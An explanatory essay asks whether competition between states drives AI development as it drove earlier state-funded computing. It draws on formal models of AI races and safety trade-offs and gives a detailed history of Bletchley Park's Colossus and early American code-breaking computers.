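# Does competition between states drive AI development as it drove earlier state-funded computing?

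## The claim, the earlier programmes and how the claim can be tested

Governments have paid for electronic computers since the first ones appeared, often to gain an advantage over a rival. During the Second World War, Britain built code-breaking machines to read German messages. The United States then spent heavily on military and intelligence computing during the Cold War, and in the 1980s it funded further research because it feared Japan's computer industry. Many officials now say that state rivalry between the United States and China is driving the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. State rivalry here means competition between governments for military, economic or political advantage.

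The US government openly describes AI development as a race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and The Hill quoted a passage in which Trump administration officials compare the contest to the space race. That November President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026 he was still describing AI as a race against China, despite fears within the industry that the technology could destroy humanity (Feng and Martínez, 2026, *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears*). A week later he told the United Nations that "whoever wins super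 intelligence wins", according to a Fox News account cited in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

Chinese state media also frame AI development as a race. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025, the Xinhua news agency celebrated it as having put China in the lead. US Senator Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

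Critics reply that the race is mainly between companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest drivers of AI innovation. It compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private US investment in 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the federal one leaves out defence and the private one covers more than research, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about thirty to one. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) traces the talk of beating China largely to the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks.

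Both accounts could be true. A company may invest for profit and still get access to federal data, or avoid regulation, because the government fears China. Judging how much each motive contributes requires examining the earlier programmes more closely, along with what "drives" means.

### The programmes used for comparison

Bletchley Park was the British code-breaking centre of the Second World War. Its staff attacked the German Enigma cipher with electromechanical machines called Bombes, and more complex teleprinter ciphers with Colossus, a partly programmable electronic machine. Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, presents the episode as an early form of today's competition, in which each side's improvement forced the other to adapt. Laird also warns that code-breaking was vital to the war but did not decide it.

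In the 1950s, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), IBM and other laboratories worked on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), the US Air Force's computer network for air defence against Soviet bombers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, credits SAGE with innovations that spread through the whole industry. They include core memory, which stored data in magnetic rings, and real-time computing, in which a machine responds to events as they happen.

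The US Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958, after Sputnik. From 1962 its computing office paid universities and firms to work on AI, time-sharing (many people using one computer at once) and the ARPANET, the network from which the Internet grew.

The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government. It was an early and demanding customer for fast computers, and it kept much of that work secret for decades.

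In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers suited to AI. The United States responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative and Britain with the Alvey Programme. Both countries saw an ally as their rival, and their fears were as much commercial as military.

None of these is as prominent in public debate as the Manhattan Project, although that project was meant to build a weapon and computing was only one of its tools. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars who make the comparison usually justify it by the size of the possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses and the strategic importance of both technologies. Nuclear history also makes people willing to discuss a wider range of policies, which helps explain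 the appeal of proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, give a less flattering explanation, that people who invoke the project borrow its authority and its implication of success. They think the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal and began in private hands, is a better comparison for AI but too mundane to catch on. The US Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, also traces its national laboratories to the Manhattan Project.

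Martin and Halina list what made the original Manhattan Project work. By 1942 physicists had settled the science, leaving a well-defined engineering problem. Refugees from Central Europe had helped to gather an unusual share of the world's experts in one country, and the war allowed the government to put them on one task. The state spent $2 billion, which Martin and Halina estimated at about $30 billion in the money of around 2019, when they were writing. Private AI investment has since exceeded that sum several times over, but it is spread across competing firms, so their point about concentration holds up better than their point about scale.

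Their last condition, fear of a German bomb, bears most directly on rivalry. The German project was nowhere near a weapon, but nobody on the Allied side knew that. A government's belief about its rival can therefore set off a crash programme even when the rival is far behind, so a historian studying the effect of rivalry has to find out what decision-makers believed at the time. In other respects the bomb is a poor guide to computing, because it had one customer and no commercial market, whereas computers could always find private buyers eventually.

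### What "drives" can mean

The claim that rivalry drives a technology involves at least four separate questions: who pays for the work, who buys the product first, who chooses the problems, and what would have happened without the rivalry. Evidence from a single programme can clearly support the claim on one question and contradict it on another.

It is easiest to establish who pays. The National Research Council reports that US federal funding for computer science research rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995. From 1976 onwards, the federal government provided roughly 70 percent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering. But a government can pay for research without having a rival in mind. For example, the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded an influential database project at the University of California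 at Berkeley, and rivalry with the Soviet Union does little to explain that grant.

A first buyer is a customer, often a government, that pays for a technology before a commercial market for it exists. It influences the technology differently from a research funder because it needs a working product and writes the specification. Early machines are expensive and unreliable, and a buyer that needs one anyway lets the manufacturer learn at the buyer's expense.

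Whether military or civilian buyers come first also determines which way technology passes between them. In spin-off, technology moves from military to civilian use. For example, defence money funded the basic methods of shading three-dimensional computer graphics in the 1960s, and consumers got them in the 1990s. In spin-on, technology moves from civilian to military use, as when an army adopts a language model that a company trained for paying subscribers. Where spin-on is the norm, other customers have already shaped a technology by the time the armed forces adopt it, so a large defence contract may be weak evidence of what drove the research.

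A state can pay for research without choosing the problems. According to the National Research Council, the managers of successful federal programmes formulated projects broadly and changed them as early results came in, which gave researchers considerable freedom. Yet the state's choice of what to fund could also sustain a field. Firms that had begun AI research in the 1960s cut it back once they saw that commercial uses were many years away, while government agencies kept funding it. DARPA funded speech recognition in the early 1970s, and a successful product that let personal computers recognise continuous speech arrived in 1997.

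That leaves the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without state rivalry. It involves two separate questions, whether the research would have gone ahead without the government and whether the government would have paid for it without the rival. The National Research Council concedes that history "cannot suggest what directions might have been taken without federal support", and it does not try to work out what would have happened without the rival. Some cases do allow a reasonable guess about the first question. IBM pioneered relational databases, which store information in linked tables, but was slow to sell them because they competed with its existing products. The government-funded Berkeley project then refined the technology and spread the expertise. Without the grant, the idea would still have existed, but its commercial use would probably have come later.

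### Pace and direction

Competition between states can affect both the pace of a technology, meaning how fast it advances, and its direction, meaning which problems, methods and uses research is steered towards. The claim that a technology would have come later without competition is about pace. The Air Force needed SAGE, its air-defence system, to produce results before bombers arrived, and this need pushed engineers towards real-time computing. Whether computing as a whole advanced faster as a result is a separate question that needs its own evidence, because engineers who worked on air defence were unavailable for other work.

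Liu and Widder draw on the historian Paul Edwards, who showed that military ambitions shaped Cold War computers and that the computers in turn made total surveillance and control seem achievable to strategists.

In AI the distinction matters most for China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, influenced by industry constraints and Beijing's policy. DeepSeek is a possible example. It trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had built to reduced specifications to comply with US export controls, and the model was competitive despite using a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its US rivals needed. The controls may have both slowed the company and steered it towards efficiency. But a company short of money would also have economised, and one case is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

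### The channels through which rivalry could act

Rivalry between governments affects laboratories only through specific channels, the most obvious being money from grants and research contracts. A guaranteed government purchase removes risk for a supplier, who can then hire a team or build a factory before any private customer has shown interest. Governments also hold data that nobody else has, and the Genesis Mission order directs officials to open federal scientific datasets for training AI models.

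Trained people are probably the slowest and most lasting channel. The National Research Council reports that in the 1990s more than half of the graduate students in computer science at universities such as MIT and Stanford had federal support. Many pioneers of computing learned their trade on SAGE, an air-defence system funded by the Air Force, and then staffed the young industry's companies and laboratories. Their skills remained useful after the system's original purpose had passed.

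Secrecy can speed research up or hold it back. Bletchley Park depended on the Germans not knowing which messages the British could read, and Laird sees a modern equivalent in guarded training data, classified applications and proprietary model weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from building on a machine they have never heard of. Secrecy can also fail. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who documented how Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's security and inferred that rival AI teams would stay close behind one another even under similar protection.

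Trade restrictions affect the rival's research. US-led controls deny China some of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. In *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap*, Chan and Castillo (2026) nevertheless found that China was catching up rapidly. They quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the remaining gap "narrow and fragile". The controls may still have slowed China, since without them there might be no gap.

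Relaxed regulation is the channel with the fewest precedents. Axios (2025) judged that the White House's July 2025 plan let industry move as fast as it wanted, in the name of global competition. The closest precedent is from 1984, when Congress eased antitrust law, partly in response to Japan, so that competing US firms could do research together. Trade restrictions and lighter regulation both cost the government little, so measuring rivalry by government spending alone would miss them.

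### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives hold letters, minutes and contract files that show historians who took a decision and what they feared at the time. This makes archives the best source on motives and on who chose the problems. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without competition between states. Hatz notes of the nuclear literature that scholars have only one course of events to study and that the record may be biased. Officials seeking money also had reason to exaggerate the enemy threat in their memoranda.

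Statisticians approach the counterfactual more directly. They compare firms, fields or regions that received more defence money, or faced tighter restrictions, with similar ones that did not. They can then estimate the size of the effect for the cases compared, but the estimate may not hold for a whole economy. For example, if a contract helps one firm by drawing engineers away from another, the comparison can show a gain even if the country as a whole had none.

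Budgets and contract records show who pays, who buys and how much is spent. They do not show what the money achieved, and they may omit secret programmes. Official texts and surveys record the reasons people give, which may differ from the reasons they act on. For example, a company that wants lighter regulation has a motive to mention China even if China plays no part in its plans.

Formal models of races are built on assumptions about how much each competitor values winning, what it knows about the others and what risks it runs. They contain no observations of their own. Modellers work out how each competitor would behave under these assumptions, and can then identify when a rival speeds a developer up, slows it down or makes no difference.

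## What models of races predict

Economists and political scientists have modelled several kinds of race, and a rival's effect on research varies between them.

### Arms races, patent races and races for prestige

In an arms race, states build up weapons because they fear one another. Political scientists usually explain this by the security dilemma: a country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all can end up spending more without becoming safer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, adds that countries are especially likely to threaten one another when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. An arms race has no fixed end, so research continues for as long as the fear lasts, and governments steer it towards military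 uses.

In a patent race, which need not involve any government, firms compete for a patent or a dominant share of a new market, and most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace the economic models of such races back to around 1980. In some of these models, a firm hurries to pre-empt a rival, but a firm that has fallen far behind may be discouraged and cut its research.

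States may also compete for prestige. Hatz cites the political scientist Barnhart's work on the role of prestige in the Space Race between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government that wants prestige has good reason to fund feats the world can see, but little reason to fund a code-breaking machine it must keep secret. Its effort may also depend on what its rival has shown in public. Before the Soviets launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower knew they had a satellite programme but did not hurry his own. After the launch he gave the American project priority, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months.

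AI development has features of all three. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that its military uses may involve one. The contest between frontier AI companies is closer to a patent race.

### A worked example

A contest devised by the economist Gordon Tullock gives a simple way to calculate how much effort rivalry produces. Each competitor decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and the chance of winning equals one's share of total effort. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first can expect to gain

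100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If one side spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, spending one more unit raises the first side's chance of winning by about *y*/(*x* + *y*)². With a prize worth 100, it should keep spending more until 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, when the last unit adds exactly one unit of expected value. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so each spends 25, where one more unit would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. Both would be better off spending 1 each, since their chances would still be even, but either could then gain by spending more.

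With *n* equal rivals and a prize of *V*, the same reasoning gives (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² each.

| Contest | Effort of each rival | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, prize of 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Four rivals, prize of 100 | 18.75 | 75 |
| Two rivals, prize of 100 plus a state premium of 10 | 27.5 | 55 |
| Two rivals, one valuing the prize at 100 and the other at 50 | 22.2 and 11.1 | 33.3 |

When four rivals compete instead of two, each spends less because it has a smaller chance of winning, but together they spend 50% more. Competition between firms can therefore produce a great deal of effort without any state involvement.

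If two governments each want their own firm to win, and each adds 10 to a commercial prize of 100 through contracts or favours, the firms' effort rises by 10 percent, in proportion to the prize. The same 10 would add only 1 percent to a commercial prize of 1,000 but would double a prize of 10. State interest of a given size could therefore have mattered much more to early computer makers, who had hardly any private customers, than to companies that expect a large commercial market.

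If only one government offers the premium, its firm spends about 27.4 and the other firm about 24.9. In this contest, one state's enthusiasm does not make the rival spend more, and spending rises on both sides only if both value winning more. Similarly, a competitor that values the prize half as much as its opponent spends half as much, and the opponent spends a little less than it would against an equal rival.

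These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows what the prize in AI is worth. The result also depends on how strongly effort affects the chance of winning, which *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) represents with an exponent on effort. The exponent is 1 in Tullock's standard case. If it were one half, two equal rivals would spend 12.5 each instead of 25. Besides adding to the prize, a state can lower the cost of research. If it halved that cost for both firms, for instance by supplying cheap electricity, they would do twice as much research for the same money.

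### Who is racing in the models

Modellers of AI races have to decide whether the competitors are firms or states, and this choice largely determines what they can conclude about state rivalry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the laboratories race, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to give them the best joint result. Gan attributes most of the extra speed to the commercial contest.

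Gan's model is good evidence that firms could race this fast without states, but not that they do. The 18 months come from a published scenario. Gan assumed that the laboratories put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest then accounts for any speed that the model's other forces cannot explain. If governments were also pressing the laboratories to hurry, the effect of that pressure would be counted as part of the commercial contest.

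*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race between firms, without foreign states. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises total speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. With enough competitors, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

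Abraham and colleagues replace the firms with two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk, without knowing what the other will choose. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk of hurrying, and they can get stuck at that pace even when both would gain by slowing down together. The model shows clearly how the security dilemma could apply to AI. But it assumes that countries guide what their firms do, which is the point in dispute, so it cannot show that state rivalry sets the pace of AI development.

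### Closeness, information and safety

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works without causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

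When the teams in this model know one another's capabilities, close races are more dangerous. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 percent.

More surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises when teams know their own capability. For two teams at full enmity, with capability ranging from 0 to 1, the risk is 50 percent if neither team knows even its own capability. It rises to about 67 percent if each team learns its own, because weak teams then know that they can win only by taking risks. With five teams that don't know even their own capability, the risk is 80 percent.

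Teams in this model don't choose how much research to do. They can speed up only by dropping precautions, so the results are more about how carefully teams work than how much effort they make.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states and add luck, so that a higher score improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. When a small lead is nearly decisive, they too find that the race is more dangerous if the states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When luck matters more, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less.

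Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), examine when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not cut corners on safety unless it catches up, so a close race is riskier. If they are very hostile and the laggard is capable, it cuts corners while still behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. One therefore cannot judge the danger well from how close the race is without also knowing how hostile the rivals are. Hatz highlights another of the model's results, that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

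Rivals do not always race. Under standard investment theory, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises it, it is better to wait when outcomes are very uncertain and mistakes are costly. Fudenberg and Koh show when competitors who fear a common disaster will hold back. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, at least one would do better to slow down, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

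They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but information has a different role in the two models. In the earlier model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it knows only to decide how much risk to take. In the later model, firms can also use what they know to detect a rival that speeds up, which makes cheating less attractive.

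There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses, as neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor a player's attitude to risk made a significant difference. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

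The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The effect depended on the player's own previous move, and when both players had just chosen safety, it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The participants were also individuals who risked a setback only to themselves, whereas governments and companies would share a catastrophe.

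### Racing against a rival who is not racing

A competitor will race if it believes its rival is racing, whether or not the rival is. In Tullock's contest with a prize of 100, a competitor does best to spend 25 if its rival spends 25. It will therefore spend 25 if it wrongly believes its rival is doing so, even if the rival is spending nothing and a token effort would have won.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl argue that the United States has made this mistake at least twice. The first time was the Manhattan Project, which was driven by fear of a German bomb. Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, because his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because arms factories needed the materials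 and labour. The American project cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl believe that without it nuclear weapons would have arrived later, including in the Soviet Union, since Soviet spies stole the project's secrets.

The other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Officials had set aside doubts from the Army and Navy, and the US government then kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years.

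Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American response by what the United States knew about Soviet strength. Khrushchev hoped that the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but he offered no proof of his claims, and the Americans hurried to catch up. The paper's figures suggest that the false belief in a missile gap explains this early rush better than it explains the eventual size of the force. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that the gap did not exist.

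A government may still be right to act on a belief that later proves false. Belfield and Ruhl themselves say that, given the limited intelligence about Germany, the American scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942. Tullock's contest helps show why. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival is spending 25 justifies spending 25, and few prizes could have mattered more than keeping Hitler from being the only leader with a nuclear weapon. But anyone who assumes a large enough prize can use this reasoning to defend almost any crash programme. The same reasoning also implies that a government should reduce its effort as evidence grows that the rival is not racing. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

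Such evidence may be harder to get for AI than for missiles. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI, leading others to spend heavily to imitate it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count aircraft, so two of them may disagree about which is ahead. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

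Governments can also underestimate a rival, as the United States did with the Soviet satellite program before Sputnik. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl reassured readers that the United States and its allies dominated high-impact AI research. China has since narrowed the gap considerably.

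## Histories of code-breaking machines and intelligence computing

Rivals in the formal models compete for a prize, but in code-breaking the rival also sets the problem, because any change to its cipher can make existing methods useless. If state rivalry ever determined what computers were for, the effect should be easy to see in code-breaking. Its effect on how fast computing developed is harder to judge, partly because governments kept the machines secret and partly because the people who built them brought skills from civilian work.

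### What Colossus did

From 1941 the German army command protected its most important radio messages with a teleprinter attachment from the Lorenz company. The British called the cipher Tunny and built Colossus to attack it. A teleprinter represents each letter as five on-or-off signals. The Lorenz machine disguised these signals with twelve wheels, which had adjustable pins around their rims. Two wheels acted on each signal, a "chi" wheel that turned at every letter and a "psi" wheel that sometimes stood still. To read a message, the code-breakers needed the pattern of pins, which at first stayed the same for weeks, and each wheel's starting position, which changed with every message.

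The codebreakers worked all this out without seeing the machine. In August 1941 a German operator sent a long message twice with small changes and the same wheel positions, which let the army cryptologist John Tiltman recover the signals that had disguised it. The mathematician Bill Tutte noticed a pattern in these signals that recurred every 41 letters, and his team deduced the rest of the machine. Until the autumn of 1942, German operators also gave away the starting positions at the head of each message. Within weeks of their stopping, Tutte found a statistical method that did not depend on operators' mistakes. The method needed too much counting to do by hand, and *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) traces the decision to mechanise to the German operators' change in procedure.

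The five chi wheels had 22 million possible combinations of starting positions, but each wheel acted on only one signal, so the code-breakers could look for two positions at a time. The first two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, giving 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible pairs. For each pair, the code-breakers removed the two wheels' contribution from the message and counted how often the first two signals either both changed or both stayed the same from one letter to the next. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, this happened more than half the time in German text, and the pattern survived encryption whenever the psi wheels stood still.

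Suppose that the two signals agree 60 percent of the time in ordinary text, and that the psi wheels stand still half the time and otherwise destroy the pattern. With the right pair of positions, the signals then agree 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 percent of the time. With a wrong pair, they agree about 50 percent of the time. In a message of 2,000 letters, the right pair scores about 1,100 and a wrong pair about 1,000. A wrong pair's score typically varies by chance by √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 22 (its standard deviation). The right pair's lead of 100 is about four and a half times as large, so there is about a 1 in 200 chance that any of the 1,270 wrong pairs will score as high.

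With 200 letters, the right pair would score only 10 above the average wrong pair, against a spread of about 7, and roughly 100 wrong pairs would do at least as well. The method therefore needed long messages, which required fast counting. Testing every pair against 2,000 letters means examining about 2.5 million letters. The table uses the machine speeds reported in Priestley and Haigh's *Colossus* (2019) and ignores pauses between passes.

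| Method | Letters per second | Time to test all 1,271 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting by hand, without a break | 1 | 29 days |
| Heath Robinson, the 1943 prototype | 2,000 | 21 minutes |
| First Colossus | 5,000 | 8.5 minutes |
| Later Colossus, testing five positions per pass | 5,000 | Just under 2 minutes |

The task determined almost every part of the design. Heath Robinson read the message from one loop of paper tape and the wheel patterns from another, and its operators struggled to keep the two in step. Colossus kept the message tape but generated the wheel patterns electronically, in twelve rings of the same lengths as the Lorenz wheels. It had five counters and printed a score only if the score passed a threshold set by the operator. Colossus normally found the positions of the chi wheels, people usually worked out the other wheels by hand, and separate machines then decrypted the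 message into German. The number of messages for which the section found chi positions rose from four or five a day in February 1944 to 20 in March, before the first Colossus was fully working.

### Why the British machine worked

Haigh and Priestley's archival research found that Colossus had official backing, contrary to popular accounts in which the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers built it largely at his own expense and against the wishes of Bletchley Park's managers. In February 1943, the Chiefs of Staff authorised full support in staff and materials for mechanising the attack on Tunny. In March, Max Newman, the mathematician in charge of the machines, called the idea for Colossus "basically the right sort of approach", though he wanted the simpler Heath Robinson first as insurance against delay. Officials also invoked Churchill's name to obtain scarce parts. The Post Office received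 this support while losing 8,500 of its 42,000 engineers to conscription.

Britain could use that priority because it already had a suitable laboratory. The Post Office ran the telephone system, and its research station at Dollis Hill in London had helped automate local exchanges in the 1930s. When war broke out, Flowers led a group of about fifty people there and was already experimenting with electronic switching. Haigh and Priestley argue that Colossus combined techniques from telephone amplifiers, automatic exchanges and teleprinter tape. The first Colossus was at Bletchley Park less than a year after Newman asked for a machine, and ten were working by the end of the war.

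American code-breakers had the same enemy as the British and more money, but most of their ambitious machines failed or came too late. The US Navy's Amber, which used microfilm, tested 800 characters a second instead of the planned 335,000, and the first one arrived after victory. An Army machine called Freak used paper tape and electronic counters, as Colossus did, but engineers abandoned it after two years because its counters and memory never worked reliably. Bell Labs could build reliable equipment, but its million-dollar machine against Enigma achieved little because the British had not shared their methods while it was being designed. After the British agreed to share their methods, the office-machine company NCR delivered 121 successful machines from mid-1943.

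This comparison is close to a test of whether rivalry is enough to speed up a technology. Urgency was similar in both countries, so it cannot explain why one programme succeeded where others failed. Engineering experience and close contact with the code-breakers explain the difference better. The war did speed up the work in Britain, since no telephone company needed a machine with 1,600 vacuum tubes in 1944, but it did so by redirecting capacity that the state had built for a civilian service. It also displaced other research, as group leaders at Dollis Hill lost staff and laboratory space to the production of Colossus.

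The exact cost of the wider effort is unknown. In *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, Smith (2021) totals the costs in surviving records at nearly £12 million, which is less than the price of two large battleships and a fraction of the true total. Officials listed the salaries of seconded Post Office engineers in an appendix under "free services rendered". Almost 9,000 people worked for the organisation by January 1945.

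### The claim to be the first computer

In *Colossus*, Copeland calls Colossus the first large-scale electronic computer, and Smith places it among the first programmable ones. If they are right, the war produced the modern computer's main features by 1944, and Britain wasted a lead by dismantling most of the machines. Copeland has suggested elsewhere that the Internet and the personal computer might have come a decade or more earlier if the machines had survived in a scientific laboratory.

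Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, examine the machine's controls and reject the claim that it was programmable. They define a programmable machine as one whose users can give it a new sequence of operations without rebuilding it. Users of Colossus could change what it counted, which wheels it advanced and which scores it printed, but not the sequence of steps. A total in its counters also could not influence the next logical test. Colossus did no arithmetic beyond counting, and nobody called it a computer at the time. Flowers usually called it a machine or a processor, although he wrote in 1983 that some features might justify regarding it as the first digital computer.

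The dispute over Colossus is partly about definitions, since plugs and switches gave operators a wide choice of logical tests. But the evidence about what the machine could do is strongly against the claim that Britain threw away a scientific computer. Priestley and Haigh could find only one way to make it multiply. The operator would have to put two small numbers on the simulated wheels and run a blank message of exactly 1,271 characters, and the largest possible product was 41 times 31.

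Newman expected to have no further use for Colossus once work on the German cipher ended, and Bletchley Park kept two of the ten machines. It kept four of the slower Robinsons, which could compare any two tapes, and ordered new ones. The United States turned down a Colossus but wanted a Robinson. Rivalry had tied the design of Colossus so closely to one enemy machine that Colossus lost most of its value when that enemy surrendered. The lasting gain was experience with large electronic circuits.

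### What secrecy held back, and what people carried out

Britain kept the code-breaking operation secret until 1974. Two years later the computer scientist Brian Randell described the code-breaking machine Colossus to a meeting of computing pioneers, many of whom had never heard of it. By contrast, the New York Times had announced ENIAC, the US Army's electronic calculator, on its front page in 1946. Engineers could visit ENIAC, criticise it and improve on it, but few could learn from Colossus.

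Newman, who had worked with Colossus, set aside counters and tape readers for future computing research and moved to the University of Manchester, where he founded a computing laboratory. In June 1948 the laboratory's "Baby" became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory. According to Copeland, Colossus and Alan Turing's pre-war theory of a universal machine both inspired Newman, and knowledge of Colossus inspired Turing's own 1945 computer design.

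Newman and Turing knew from Colossus that thousands of unreliable tubes could work together reliably, which many engineers doubted. Colossus did not store a program, so it did not give them the plan of a modern computer. Most builders followed the plan in a 1945 report by the mathematician John von Neumann, which circulated openly in the United States. Manchester's engineers, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, had worked on radar and developed the Baby's memory from radar tubes. Without Colossus, Britain would probably still have built stored-program computers in the late 1940s, perhaps with less confidence at the start. Flowers returned to his prewar work on electronic telephone exchanges.

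### Code-breakers as buyers of fast computers

The US Navy tried to keep its wartime code-breaking experts together. In 1946 members of its code-breaking group founded Engineering Research Associates (ERA) in St Paul, Minnesota, and the Navy supported the firm with contracts. ERA first built special-purpose machines. In the summer of 1946, a Navy code-breaker named James Pendergrass attended a course on designing electronic computers at the University of Pennsylvania. He reported that one general-purpose machine could handle many code-breaking problems, which appealed to the Navy because its opponents kept changing their ciphers. The Navy ordered such a machine from ERA, and in December 1950 the company delivered Atlas, one of the first stored-program computers in the United States.

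This time the work reached the market. ERA sold a version of Atlas as the 1101, and its more successful 1103 grew out of a second machine for the code-breakers. ERA co-founder William Norris later started Control Data, where Seymour Cray, a former ERA engineer, designed the fastest computers of the 1960s. As the first buyer, the government had paid for the team and its early mistakes. Atlas was a general-purpose computer, so the results were also useful outside code-breaking.

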